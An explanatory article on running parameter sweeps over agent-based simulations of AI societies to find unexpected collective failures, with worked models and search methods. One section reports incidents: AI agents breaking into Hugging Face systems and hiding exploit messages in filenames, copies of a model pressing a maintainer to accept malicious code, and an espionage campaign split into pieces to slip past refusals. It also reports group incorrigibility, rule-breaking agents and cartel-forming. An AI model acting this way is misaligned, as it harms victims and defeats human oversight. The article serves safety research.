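# Parameter sweeps in simulated AI societies as a search for surprising failures

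## Why test a whole society of AI systems instead of each system alone?

A parameter sweep means running one computer simulation at many different settings and comparing the outcomes. AI safety researchers have begun to use sweeps on simulated societies in which many AI systems interact, sometimes with people and institutions as well. They are looking for settings at which the population as a whole does harm that nobody would have predicted from examining its members one by one. The method draws on economics and statistical physics, where such simulations have a long history, and on newer work about what happens when AI systems deal mostly with each other.

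An *agent* is a component of the simulation that acts. It may follow a written rule (cut the price when stock is left over), a learning algorithm, or a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. An *agent-based model* is a simulation that computes collective behaviour from what individual agents do and how they interact. The programmer writes rules for the agents, and a market crash, if there is one, results from their behaviour during the run. A *parameter* is a number or setting that the researcher fixes beforehand, such as the size of the population or the share of harmful agents in it. Chance usually affects a run too, for instance by determining which agents meet first, and the *seed* is the number that fixes those random events. Rule-following agents with the same parameters and the same seed will repeat a run exactly. Running one setting with fifty different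 seeds shows how much the outcome depends on chance.

A *phase* is a region of parameter space (the space of all possible settings) in which the simulation shows the same kind of collective behaviour. Ice, for example, is much the same at −15 °C and −10 °C, but around zero a single degree turns it to liquid. Bouchaud (2024), in *Navigating through Economic Complexity*, gives two reasons to expect something similar from agent-based models. There are usually far fewer distinct phases than parameters, and well inside a phase a small change of settings has a small effect. If so, a short list of phases can summarise thousands of runs. Bouchaud therefore recommends finding the phases and their boundaries before trying to fit a model to real data, as *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models* (2013) had already advised. Close to a boundary, however, the outcome can swing widely even in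 a very large system.

Bouchaud's own example is Mark-0, a toy economy. Firms that make more than they can sell cut production and dismiss workers, firms with unmet demand hire, and a firm goes bankrupt once its debt passes a set multiple of its expected sales. The two parameters that matter most are this debt limit and the speed of hiring relative to firing. When hiring is too slow relative to firing, the economy collapses into mass unemployment. When it is fast enough, a generous debt limit gives full employment with inflation, and a tight one gives a steady trickle of bankruptcies and some unemployment. With a debt limit between these, times are mostly good but sudden crises occur, even though there is no outside shock and no rule that specifies a crisis. Bouchaud calls the result a genuine surprise, and a safety researcher would hope to find this kind of result in a sweep before the real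 system produces it.

### How safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Most safety tests give one model a set of questions or tasks and score the answers. *Systemic evaluation* tests the behaviour of a whole interacting population. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, make the basic case for it: agents that each pass their own tests can still fail together, and such failures often need time to emerge and spread, so a question-and-answer test will generally miss them. The usual word for this is emergence. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, define emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that one cannot deduce from its single components and that arises through their interaction. (In a simulation the rules do determine the outcome, so "cannot deduce" amounts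 to "cannot deduce without running it".)

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a failure that testing each agent alone would have missed. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held facts of its own that should have changed the decision. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly almost every time. In groups running Mythos 5, the best model tested, a majority chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17 to 36% for groups running the other models.

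Feedback is one way this happens. When a city widens a road, driving becomes easier, more people drive, and the jam comes back. In any system whose parts adjust to one another, an intervention changes the behaviour it was designed around, which is why direct attempts at control often fail. A single failed attempt proves little, since planners can learn from it and try again, but simulation lets them do so without a real society bearing the consequences of each attempt.

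Agents also affect each other through whatever they share. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that asked for a slot thirty times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. Asking often is a reasonable way for one agent to get a job through, and it causes serious problems only when every agent does it.

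AI systems are more likely than people to all do the same thing, because copies of one model tend to act alike in similar situations. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their shared code the same name. Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even across companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found correlated errors in forecasting, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind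 on 568 yes-or-no questions.

How worrying these numbers are depends on what they are compared with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that hard questions catch out many models at once, so two models can agree more than chance would predict without any real dependence between them. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75 to the power of 20) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. But every firm had the same job description, and twenty competent human recruiters would also have agreed on many of the rejections. A thousand agents that make the same mistake on the same day do the same harm whether they share training data or the question was just hard. The cause does matter for the remedy, since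 a wider choice of suppliers helps only if the mistake comes from shared training.

Agents can also upset an arrangement without making any mistake, by making some action easier. Leibo (2024), in a short talk called *AGI-Complete Evaluation*, calls this "equilibrium selection risk". An equilibrium here is a state of affairs that persists because nobody gains by departing from it alone. Many conventions and institutions are equilibria, and some of them last only because a certain action is difficult. A fishery can be sustainable while everyone uses nets but not once people start using dynamite. Restaurants can take free bookings by telephone as long as nobody has an assistant that will reserve ten tables and cancel nine. Leibo's more serious example is misinformation, which anyone can now produce in any quantity. As more people change their behaviour, the rest have a stronger incentive to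 do the same, so the whole shift can take only months or a few years. The result can also be better than what it replaced. In Leibo's illustration, a society at an equilibrium worth 2 to each side may move to one worth 1 or to one worth 3.

Even properties that safety researchers build into a model may not carry over to a group. An AI system is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows formally that individually corrigible agents can be incorrigible as a group once each considers the others' likely moves.

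The experimental evidence that a model behaves differently among other models is more limited. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents for 15 days, four with a single model each and one with a mixture of all four models. Agents running Grok, xAI's model, broke the explicit rules against violence, theft and arson in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. The rate for Claude agents rose from zero in their own town to 0.04% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues conclude that the unit of safety analysis should be the deployed system, including its population and environment, rather than the model. The general conclusion is plausible, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents, the figures come from one representative run per town, and the all-Grok town died out within four days, so the two Grok rates come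 from very different circumstances.

### What the incidents added

Harmful interactions between AI agents are no longer only a matter of theory and toy experiments. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) describes three real cases. In a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and used filenames inside a compromised package manager as a hidden message board for sharing exploits. During tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories while pressing a volunteer maintainer to accept malicious code. A hacking group known as GTG-1002 had Claude split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces, which other Claude agents then carried out.

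The espionage case is the clearest example of a safety property that fails to compose, because refusals and monitoring were applied to one piece at a time and each piece looked innocent. The Hugging Face case is less clear. One agent cited "peers doing it" in its written reasoning as a reason to continue the attack, which suggests that the group made its members behave worse. But an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, and OpenAI had switched off its monitoring and was using models with weakened refusals. Anderson also expects groups of rogue agents to drift towards more ambitious goals than their members began with, since an agent with a large goal has more reason to recruit others. The swarm in the Hugging Face case offers little support for this, because it kept to the modest aim of finding the answers to its test.

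Anderson's remaining lessons apply more directly to sweeps. Copies of one model can go wrong together when they meet the same trigger in a shared environment, even if none of them has a lasting hidden goal. Training against one group failure can also cause another. For example, agents that learn to defer to a coordinator may collude too readily. When Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, the model began to form illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition, and stopped when Anthropic removed that training. Agents therefore seem to fail when they are either too ready or not ready enough to go along with their peers. Finding the safe range requires varying this readiness and observing a whole population. Developers' published safety documents include little testing of this kind. In the document for Claude Opus 5, Anderson found only Vending Bench Arena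 and some basic capability tests.

### From the worry to a method

AI systems affect a society in two stages. Developers release agents with certain properties into certain positions, and then the agents interact with each other and with everything else. Alignment research has concentrated on the agents' properties. Leibo proposed using agent-based modelling to study the rest of this process, particularly because the simulated agents improve as AI does, so the evaluation improves along with the systems it evaluates. Researchers could use such a simulation to test whether more transparency between agents raises or lowers general welfare, or how strict a model's refusals should be when a tenth of its users are malicious and when only a thousandth are.

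Researchers who simulate a whole society have only enough computing power to test a sparse sample of starting conditions. Realism can conflict with safety, since the most realistic experiment gives capable agents access to the real internet. Larger experiments also produce more output for someone to read and interpret. The results may shift estimates slightly without ever revealing a new danger, and a finding from a small, short simulation may not apply to a large, long-lived society.

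In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) propose studying such societies in their own right, rather than as simulations of human ones. They require four things of a true agent society: members with objectives of their own, shared rules, autonomy, and enough scale and sustained interaction for collective patterns to form. They think no existing system has all four. Most usefully for sweeps, they ask researchers to turn each property into adjustable quantities. Autonomy might become the number of actions open to an agent, or the frequency of audits. Governance might become a choice of communication channels and penalties. The settings also constrain each other, because very strict rules leave nothing to observe and very complex societies make it hard to tell what caused an outcome. By this standard, a population of agents that follow fixed rules is not a society,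 and Lee and colleagues say the same of today's trading algorithms. A sweep over such agents can still expose a mechanism, but that is a more modest claim than a finding about an agent society.

Put together, these ideas give a procedure with four steps.

1. **Build** an agent-based model of the situation, as simple as it can be while still containing the interaction in question.
2. **Sweep** it: run it at many combinations of parameters, with several seeds at each.
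3. **Map** the phases, and find where one gives way to another.
4. **Judge** each phase on whether it is bad and whether anyone expected it. The ones that are both are what the search is for.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) comes close to this programme. It searches parameter space for structural weaknesses using mathematical models that take little compute, before anyone runs a large simulation with language models. In its model, each person holds values V, a personal AI assistant holds an estimate M of those values, and E stands for the values that would serve the person best in present conditions. At each step, the assistant closes a fraction λ of the gap between M and V. The person's values move by α(M − V) + w(E − V), plus a pull towards the neighbours and some noise. So α measures how strongly the assistant draws its user towards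 its estimate of their values, and w measures how fast the person learns from experience.

Now let conditions change at a steady speed v, and leave out neighbours and noise. In the long run V and M must both move at speed v as well. For the assistant to keep up, λ(V − M) must equal v, so its picture trails the person by v/λ. Putting that into the person's rule gives

E − V = (v/w)(1 + α/λ).

Without an assistant, the person would lag behind events by v/w. With an assistant, at α = 0.5 and λ = 0.05, the lag is eleven times as long. Each assistant would do well in a test of faithfulness to its user, yet a population of them lags behind events. Tomašev and colleagues call this danger value lock-in. In this simplified version, the lag grows smoothly, with no phase boundary. The full model adds sudden shocks and social influence, and they explore it by simulation.

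Unlike a single-model test, a sweep gives researchers control over an agent's surroundings. Across 15 scenarios, *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) repeated every condition several times and changed only the rules of interaction, such as who can talk to whom or what earns a reward, while each agent kept its role, instructions and goal. If harm appears in one condition and not in another, the make-up of the individual agents cannot explain the difference. The operator of a marketplace could also act on such a result, because it shows under which arrangements the harm occurs. Such testing is demanding, though. Reid and colleagues note that the number of possible system states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and that chance makes repetition necessary, so existing tests rely on simplified simulations that differ greatly from real deployments.

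### The objection from a single dominant system

Some researchers think there will be no society of AI systems worth simulating, because they expect a centralised takeoff, in which one system passes some threshold of ability, improves itself very quickly and soon outmatches all the others combined. Everything would then depend on that system's internals, and studying interactions between systems would be wasted effort.

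More work on systemic evaluation is worth doing as long as a future with many AI systems has a substantial probability and few people are working on it, even if power may end up with one system. If one system does win, earlier interactions among many systems may influence which one it is and what it is like. Agents clever enough to be dangerous may also be clever enough to resolve their conflicts, but early choices about incentives and institutions could determine whether they are able to. A more serious limitation is that systemic evaluation depends on single-model alignment work succeeding first, at least partly. If developers cannot make a single agent reasonably dependable, knowing how well-behaved agents interact will not help much.

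## How is a simple simulation of such a society built?

Writing a theory as a program forces the modeller to specify mechanisms that a verbal theory can leave vague. Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, quote the AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum, who wrote in 1963 that a simulation will not run if its author forgets a necessary mechanism. It will still run if the mechanism is wrong, so a working program does not show that the theory is correct. Modellers have a common format for recording their choices, called ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details). In the University of Twente's *ODD Protocol*, the modeller first states a clear question, problem or hypothesis, then describes the agents and their properties, and then the order in which things happen.

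*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a good example. The model is designed to show what happens when many AI assistants, each acting for its own user, share one resource, such as an online service that slows down for everybody under heavy traffic. Each agent is a strategy for a game of 20 rounds. In each round it cooperates or defects, and its only information about the others is how many of them cooperated in the previous round. The agents play in anonymous groups of 4, 16, 64 or 256 and cannot talk to each other.

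The shared resource comes in three versions. In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or puts it into a pot, which the game doubles and splits equally. A contributor in a group of n gives up one unit and gets 2/n back from it, which is half a unit in a group of four and less than a hundredth of a unit in a group of 256. Yet a group in which everyone contributes ends up with twice as much as one in which nobody does. In the second version, a disaster strikes unless at least half the players contribute to preventing it. In the third, players harvest a shared stock, such as a forest. If everyone shows restraint, they take half the stock and it grows back in full, but if everyone takes double, nothing is left after one round and it never grows back.

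Other models give the meetings more structure. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) had groups of 32 language-model agents discuss a maths problem or a political statement over a fixed network. Each link was either friendly or unfriendly, and each agent had a separate inbox for each kind. All the agents revised their opinions simultaneously, eight times. Simultaneous updates can produce oscillations by themselves, so El and colleagues also staggered the updates and got similar results.

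The modeller must also decide what to measure. Willis and colleagues add up everyone's rewards and rescale the total so that 0 is the worst possible result and 1 the best, which makes different games and group sizes comparable. But very different outcomes can produce the same number. In El and colleagues' groups, an average opinion of zero could mean that nobody had a strong opinion or that two opposing camps cancelled each other out, so they also recorded the average of the squared opinions. A group split evenly between +1 and −1 scores 1 on that measure, while a group split evenly between +0.2 and −0.2 scores 0.04.

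Any number in the program could become a parameter, but most stay fixed. Willis and colleagues sweep the share of selfish strategies and the size of the group, with 200 random draws for each mixture, and keep the number of rounds and the doubling of the pot fixed. The forest's capacity doesn't need to be swept because it only changes the units of reward.

### An illustration: the over-booked restaurants

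Leibo's story of assistants that over-book restaurants is small enough to work through by hand. The illustrative model here is based on that story, and its numbers are invented.

The restaurants around one square have T tables between them, and D diners want one table each. A share a of the diners use assistants that each try to book k tables, keep one, and cancel the rest too late for anyone else to use them. The other diners ask for one table. The number of requests is

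D(1 − a) + Dak = D[1 + a(k − 1)],

and the book is full, with requests failing, once this exceeds T. Rearranged, that is

a > (T/D − 1)/(k − 1).

With 100 tables and 80 diners, 20 tables would normally stand empty. The threshold is 25% of diners at k = 2, 6.25% at k = 5 and 2.5% at k = 11. At k = 11, two diners are enough to take up the 20 spare tables, and a third causes a shortage in the square. The threshold depends on T and D only through their ratio, so a sweep for this boundary can treat them as one parameter.

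Who loses out depends on the booking order, which the formula leaves out. Suppose a quarter of the diners have assistants with k = 5. If the assistants book first, the twenty assistants take all 100 tables, the sixty ordinary diners get nothing, and 80 tables are empty that evening. If the ordinary diners book first, all sixty eat. A random order is more neutral, and the seed then determines who gets a table. On average, each request succeeds with probability s, which is T divided by the number of requests. The table gives the averages for k = 5.

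| Diners with assistants | Requests | Chance per request | Diners who eat, of 80 | Fee that makes an assistant not worth having |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 6.25% | up to 100 | 100% | 80 | any fee |
| 25% | 160 | 62.5% | 57 | 17% of a meal's value |
| 50% | 240 | 42% | 54 | 45% |
| 100% | 400 | 25% | 61 | about 105% |

Even in this simple simulation, one result is slightly surprising. Fewer people eat in the square when half the diners have assistants than when all of them do, because when everyone has one, each assistant gets so few tables that it has few to cancel.

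The share a has been fixed so far, but it can change if diners switch each week to whichever way of booking worked better the week before. Below the threshold, an assistant gives its user no advantage. Above it, assistant users get tables more often than other diners, so more people switch. This worsens the odds for those without an assistant, and the switching continues until everybody has one and about 19 of the 80 diners don't get a table.

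Restaurants can respond, as in Leibo's story, by charging a fee c for each cancelled table. An assistant raises its user's chance of eating from s to 1 − (1 − s)^k, and on average it has ks − [1 − (1 − s)^k] tables to cancel. If a meal is worth v, the assistant is worth having only when

c/v < [1 − (1 − s)^k − s] / [ks − 1 + (1 − s)^k].

The last column of the table comes from this formula. The fee doesn't move the first boundary, because c is not in that boundary's formula, but it creates a second one. With a fee of 17% of a meal's value, the book still fills up once 6.25% of diners have assistants. Between 6.25% and 25%, assistants cost more than they bring in, so people give them up and the problem goes away. Above 25%, they spread to everyone. A fee of half a meal's value raises this tipping point to about 54%. The 17% fee is enough if it is introduced while fewer than a quarter of diners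 have assistants, but once everyone has one, the fee has to exceed the value of the meal.

### Four ways for an agent to decide

The diners follow a rule written by hand, but they could instead use a learning algorithm, a language model, or a formula fitted to a language model's choices.

**Hand-written rules** take almost no compute to run, and a result is easy to trace back to its cause. A classic example is the Bass model of how new products spread, which *Too Human to Model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2025) restates as a rule for agents. Each year, an agent adopts the product if one random number between 0 and 1 falls below p (the pull of advertising), or if another falls below q times the share of its neighbours who already have it. Raising p makes adoption take off earlier, and raising q makes the later part of the curve steeper. But the modeller has to anticipate every factor that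 matters, as *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) points out. Rules are also a useful baseline. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) ran rule-following agents over the same parameter space as its language models to see how far simple tendencies could account for the models' behaviour.

**Learning algorithms** adjust to results. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) uses two simple ones as benchmarks. Reinforcement learning repeats whatever has earned the most reward, and fictitious play picks the best reply to the partner's recent choices. Willis and colleagues let users learn by imitation. A user compares earnings with a random peer and copies the peer's choice of model and attitude with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βg)), where g is the peer's lead in earnings and β sets how strongly earnings count. Learners can find behaviour that nobody programmed. If the diners'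 assistants could choose k, they would work out the most profitable number of bookings and would probably exploit any loophole in the fee. But learners need many rounds of practice at each setting of a sweep. They also need a reward, and a modeller who includes a bonus for cooperating has not shown that cooperation emerges. In a simulated delivery service, *MLC-Agent* (2025) found that learners completed more orders than agents on fixed routes, and that reinforcement learning adapted better than language models did.

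**Language models** can plan, remember and interact in ways that are hard to specify in advance, which is the argument *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) gives for using them. They also require by far the most computation. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), a single run of 17 agents over 100 steps took 1,700 model calls. At that rate, a modest grid of 100 settings with five seeds each would take 850,000.

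Their experiment also showed that the wording of the prompt, a parameter other kinds of agent do not have, can change the outcome. The agents sat on a circle, read where the others were, and chose to move forward, move back or stay. With positive coupling, meaning that agents moved in the direction they chose, GPT agents lined up in every run when they read the positions as a few summary numbers, and in none when they read a histogram. With Claude, the result was reversed at the stronger of two coupling settings. A sweep should therefore vary the prompt's wording too. Repeating such a run also requires the exact model version, prompt, sampling settings and seed, and *VISA* (2026), a proposed format for describing simulations, warns that even this may not be enough, because providers change their models.

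Willis and colleagues avoid most of the cost by asking a language model once for a strategy in plain words and then having the same model turn it into Python code. They collected 9,216 strategies from three models this way and could then run games among hundreds of agents without further model calls. Developers can read the code before anyone deploys it. But such an agent cannot work out a new response to a situation its code does not cover.

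When researchers swap one kind of rule for another, they should keep everything else the same. *SocioVerse2* (2026) does this with classic models, such as those of flocking birds and segregated neighbourhoods. It builds each one twice, once with the original rule and once with a language model, and gives both versions the same observations and the same list of possible actions.

### Replacing the language model with a formula

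A *surrogate* is an approximation that replaces the language model during the run and takes less compute. The most literal kind is a lookup table. *Indirect tipping* (2026) prompts the model with every possible memory state, stores the probability the model assigns to each allowed choice, and has the simulated agents choose according to those probabilities. This works only if the memory is small enough to list all its states.

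Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, fits a surrogate formula with two to twelve parameters. The method has seven steps. Itkin first classifies what each agent perceives, which predicts how the surrogate's error will change with population size, and then checks that the quantity of interest depends on behaviour at all. Itkin next asks the language model a few hundred to a few thousand questions, using the original simulation's prompts, and fits the formula to the answers. Finally, Itkin calculates the expected error from the fitted formula, runs the society at many sizes, and compares the outcome with the published one.

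The main test case was EconAgent, a simulated economy in which each household is a language model that decides every month whether to work and how much to spend. Itkin's substitute household has twelve coefficients. Collecting 3,000 decisions from the model DeepSeek cost $0.44, and collecting 6,000 cost $0.67. A hundred households make 3,000 decisions in two and a half simulated years, so for the price of part of one run, a researcher can run the substitute as many times as a laptop can manage. Itkin estimates that one run of a thousand language-model agents can cost tens of dollars and take tens of hours.

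The check on the quantity of interest immediately exposed a problem. EconAgent reports that its simulation reproduces Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall as unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.92. When households instead decided whether to work by tossing a coin, the correlation was −0.998. Output in this economy depends almost entirely on how many people work, so the correlation doesn't show anything about how the households behave.

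The Phillips curve (inflation rises as unemployment falls) depends on the agents' behaviour. EconAgent's published correlation between the two was −0.62. When the prompt had DeepSeek reason before answering, Itkin's surrogates gave −0.73 or −0.66, depending on the wording. Without that reasoning, they gave −0.43 or +0.04. A surrogate therefore represents one model under one prompt, and a sweep over it has the same limitation.

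The more ambitious part is the theory of how agents' perception affects the surrogate's error. If all agents react to the same figure, such as the national inflation rate, their individual quirks average out and the error shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the population size. If each community has its own news feed, its members err in the same direction, so adding people reduces the error only if it also adds communities. Itkin made five predictions for each of the household's two decisions. All five held for spending, but two failed for work. When each household misread the inflation signal in its own way, the error should have kept shrinking as N grew, but it levelled off at 0.018.

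Itkin traced this to the way willingness to work levels off as the signal rises. Because the response curve bends, the average response to misread signals differs from the response to the average signal. If A(g) is the response to signal g and the misreadings have variance σ², the gap is about ½A″(g)σ², however many households there are. The fitted formula gives a gap of 0.018, which matches the observed one, although Itkin found this explanation only after the predictions had failed. The theory's three central predictions then held for 12 of 13 sets of answers, taken from five companies' models. Itkin added the predictions and results to the repository together, so readers can't verify from the record which came first.

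In Itkin's simulated market, surrogate traders fitted to language models followed trends and copied their peers, as they should, but the market did not produce the occasional extreme price swings that real ones do. Those swings appeared only when Itkin increased how far each trade moves the price. That setting is a property of the market, so questioning the traders could not have supplied its value.

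A surrogate that predicts individuals well can still get the group wrong, because its errors feed into its later predictions. El and colleagues fitted a short formula to their 9,600 groups, in which an agent's next opinion depends on its friendly neighbours, its unfriendly neighbours and its own leaning. The formula predicted the next opinion with 75 to 86% accuracy, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. When it was given only the opening opinions and run forward on its own predictions, it scored 61 to 77%. It predicted the overall mix of outcomes better, with the shares of groups that converged, split or switched sides off by about 3 to 5 percentage points on average.

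Itkin's *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) reanalysed the same data. On new questions, adding the neighbours' opinions to the formula improved the forecasts of individuals and, on average, of groups. Adding past opinions as well improved the individual forecasts in 15 of 16 comparisons, with no clear gain for the groups. In the most extreme case, which Itkin picked out afterwards for that reason, Llama agents discussed politics on an unfamiliar network. Adding the neighbours' opinions improved the individual forecasts but raised the error in the group's average opinion from 0.42 to 0.53, on a scale from −1 to +1. A formula that ignored the other agents had an error of 0.17. All three of Ezaki and colleagues' surrogates passed tests on fixed inputs, but the training data for two of them did not cover the situations that arise when agents interact.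 A sensible precaution is to run the full simulation a few times with the real language model and compare its group outcomes with the surrogate's.

### Why keep the parts few?

Simple simulations have few parameters partly because the number of combinations grows so quickly. With ten values for each parameter, three parameters give a thousand combinations and six give a million. But modellers kept their models small long before they had to pay for calls to AI models, because a small model lets them identify what caused a result. In the restaurant model, only a few things could have caused a given result.

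Zeng and colleagues show how quickly this is lost by imagining a Bass model whose agents are language models. Novy loves gadgets, and Stony distrusts them. Each step of the model covers a year, so a conversation of perhaps ten turns has to represent a year's change of mind. If the researchers let the two talk freely, most of the conversation is small talk. If they tell Stony to weigh the price and count the neighbours who have adopted, the conversation is redundant and the model reduces to the Bass rule. Zeng and colleagues conclude that such agents are too detailed to reveal a mechanism and too artificial to count as realistic. Better language models would not remove this objection, because it already assumes that the technical problems are solved.

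*From KISS to KIDS*, a 2005 paper by Edmonds and Moss, argues instead for an "anti-simplistic" approach. KISS stands for "keep it simple, stupid" and KIDS for "keep it descriptive, stupid". They would start with whatever detail the evidence supports and remove it only once it proves unnecessary. This argument has some force when the goal is to find unexpected failures. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have only two actions, cannot communicate and never revise their strategies, and that their users have no brand loyalty and pay nothing to switch. In the restaurant model, nobody can book under a false name to dodge the fee, sell a table on, or take more bookings than there are tables. A sweep of that model can reveal surprising consequences of the actions it includes, but no setting will produce a failure that depends on false names.

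The two approaches combine fairly well. A simple model with hand-written rules needs little compute, so researchers can run it across many settings. They can then replace the rules with language models at a few of those settings, particularly near a boundary, to see whether the models do something the rules did not allow.

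## How can many parameter settings be searched with a limited number of runs?

Suppose a simulation has five parameters and a researcher wants to try ten values of each. That gives 100,000 combinations, and running each with twelve seeds takes 1.2 million runs. At one second per run, the sweep would take two weeks on a single processor. With language-model agents like those of Ezaki and colleagues, it would require about two billion model calls.

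Twelve seeds can also miss a rare failure. If a setting fails in 5% of its runs, twelve runs have only a 46% chance of including at least one failure. Researchers with fast simulations can repeat each setting far more often. *Cooperation Is Not Enough*, which models groups that share a natural resource, ran each of its 6,480 combinations of settings 5,000 times, for a total of 32.4 million runs. Few researchers could afford that many runs with language models, so most have to decide which settings to leave out.

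### Why changing one parameter at a time fails

The simplest way to limit the number of runs is to start from one setting and change a single parameter at a time. The restaurant model from the previous section shows what this can miss. In a larger square with 1,000 tables and 800 diners, a share a of the diners have assistants that each try to book k tables. Requests exceed tables when a(k − 1) is more than 0.25. If a ranges from 1% to 10% in steps of 1%, and k from 2 to 11, there are 100 combinations.

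When 1% of people have assistants (a) and each assistant books two tables (k), the restaurants receive 808 requests. Raising either a to 10% or k to 11 increases this to 880. The 19 settings tested this way all stay well below the 1,000 tables available. Raising both produces 1,600 requests, and 47 of the 100 combinations of a and k cause a shortage. Changing one parameter at a time misses all 47, because extra bookings per assistant add few requests when few people have assistants, and extra assistants add few when each books only two tables. With five parameters at ten values each, this method covers 46 of 100,000 settings.

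### Choosing the settings in advance

A full grid runs every combination of the chosen parameter values, so it catches failures that need several changes together, unless they occur only between those values. But many of the runs are redundant. With five parameters at ten values each, the grid has 100,000 settings. If only two of the parameters matter, those settings contain just 100 different combinations of the two, each tried 1,000 times.

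Random sampling avoids this repetition, since every setting has a new value of every parameter. Its chance of finding a failure depends only on how much of parameter space the failure occupies. If that share is p, then n random settings include at least one failing setting with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a failure occurs only when three parameters are each in a particular tenth of their range, a randomly chosen setting has a 0.1% chance of producing it, and a 95% chance of finding it takes about 3,000 settings. If the failure depends on five parameters in this way, the chance per setting falls to 0.001% and the number of settings rises to about 300,000.

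Most runs at random settings may produce the same result. In *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance* (2025), 90.8% of random settings of the Gray-Scott model, a simulation of reacting chemicals that can form spots and stripes, produced a uniform picture. The share was 19.0% for Lenia, a simulation of lifelike moving patterns, so the share of wasted runs depends heavily on the system.

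Latin hypercube sampling spreads the settings more evenly than random sampling does. For 100 settings, it divides the range of each parameter into 100 slices and uses every slice exactly once. If the system fails whenever one particular parameter is in its top 1%, the Latin hypercube is certain to include a failure, while 100 random settings miss it 37% of the time. But if the failure needs two parameters to be in their top 10% together, the Latin hypercube misses it 33% of the time, hardly better than random sampling's 37%. Brueckner and Parunak (2003), in *Resource-Aware Exploration of the Emergent Dynamics of Simulated Systems*, describe Latin squares, an older design of the same family, as unable to detect interactions between parameters. That criticism would be too strong for the Latin hypercube, which varies all the parameters at once, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular combination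 will be tested. Another common design, the Sobol sequence, places each new setting in a gap between earlier ones.

After the runs are finished, *sensitivity analysis* estimates how much of the variation in an outcome comes from each parameter. Researchers often use it to decide which parameters they can stop varying, which is risky if they look only at separate effects. A parameter's separate effect is the variance of the average outcome across that parameter's values, divided by the total variance. In the earlier example, failure needs two parameters in their top tenth. If the outcome is scored 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, each of the two has a separate effect of 0.0009/0.0099, or 9%, and the remaining 82% of the variance comes from their combination. A researcher who saw only the separate effects might fix both parameters at ordinary values and never see the failure again.

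Measures that include interactions would give each parameter 91% and prevent this mistake. But they also average over the whole parameter space, so a failure that occupies a thousandth of that space barely affects them if the outcome also varies for ordinary reasons.

### Using early results to place later runs

All the designs so far fix the settings before any results come in. An adaptive search uses earlier results to choose the next settings. A genetic algorithm, for instance, first runs random settings and scores each one. It then combines parameter values from pairs of high-scoring settings, alters them slightly, runs the new settings, and repeats.

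An optimisation algorithm can search for failures if its score measures how badly things go. Stonedahl and Wilensky (2010) applied a genetic algorithm to the Artificial Anasazi, a simulation of how an ancestral Pueblo people chose their farmland. The algorithm looked for the small parameter changes that would move the model furthest from its calibrated behaviour. Such a search changes several parameters at once, so it can find combinations that testing one parameter at a time would miss. Chérel, Cottineau and Reuillon (2015), in *Beyond Corroboration*, object that this method covers only a small range of parameter settings, needs a reference behaviour to depart from, and narrows towards a single worst case when there may be several.

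A score can also lead the search away from its target. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013) describes simulated robots in a maze. If the score rewards closeness to the exit, the search gets stuck in a dead end near the exit, because the correct route first leads away from it. The paper's other example comes from Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by choosing the ones they like from a set of variations. Users had bred a picture of a skull in 74 generations. When the score was resemblance to that skull, the same algorithm failed to reproduce it in 20 attempts of 30,000 generations each.

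Brueckner and Parunak instead give higher scores to parameter settings that show a sign of being near a boundary. In their simulation, each agent tried to choose a colour that differed from its neighbours' colours, and news of a change took time to arrive. When agents reconsidered too often, they kept fixing conflicts that a neighbour had already fixed, which recreated them. Performance shifted suddenly from good to this thrashing, and near the boundary the same parameters could lead to either.

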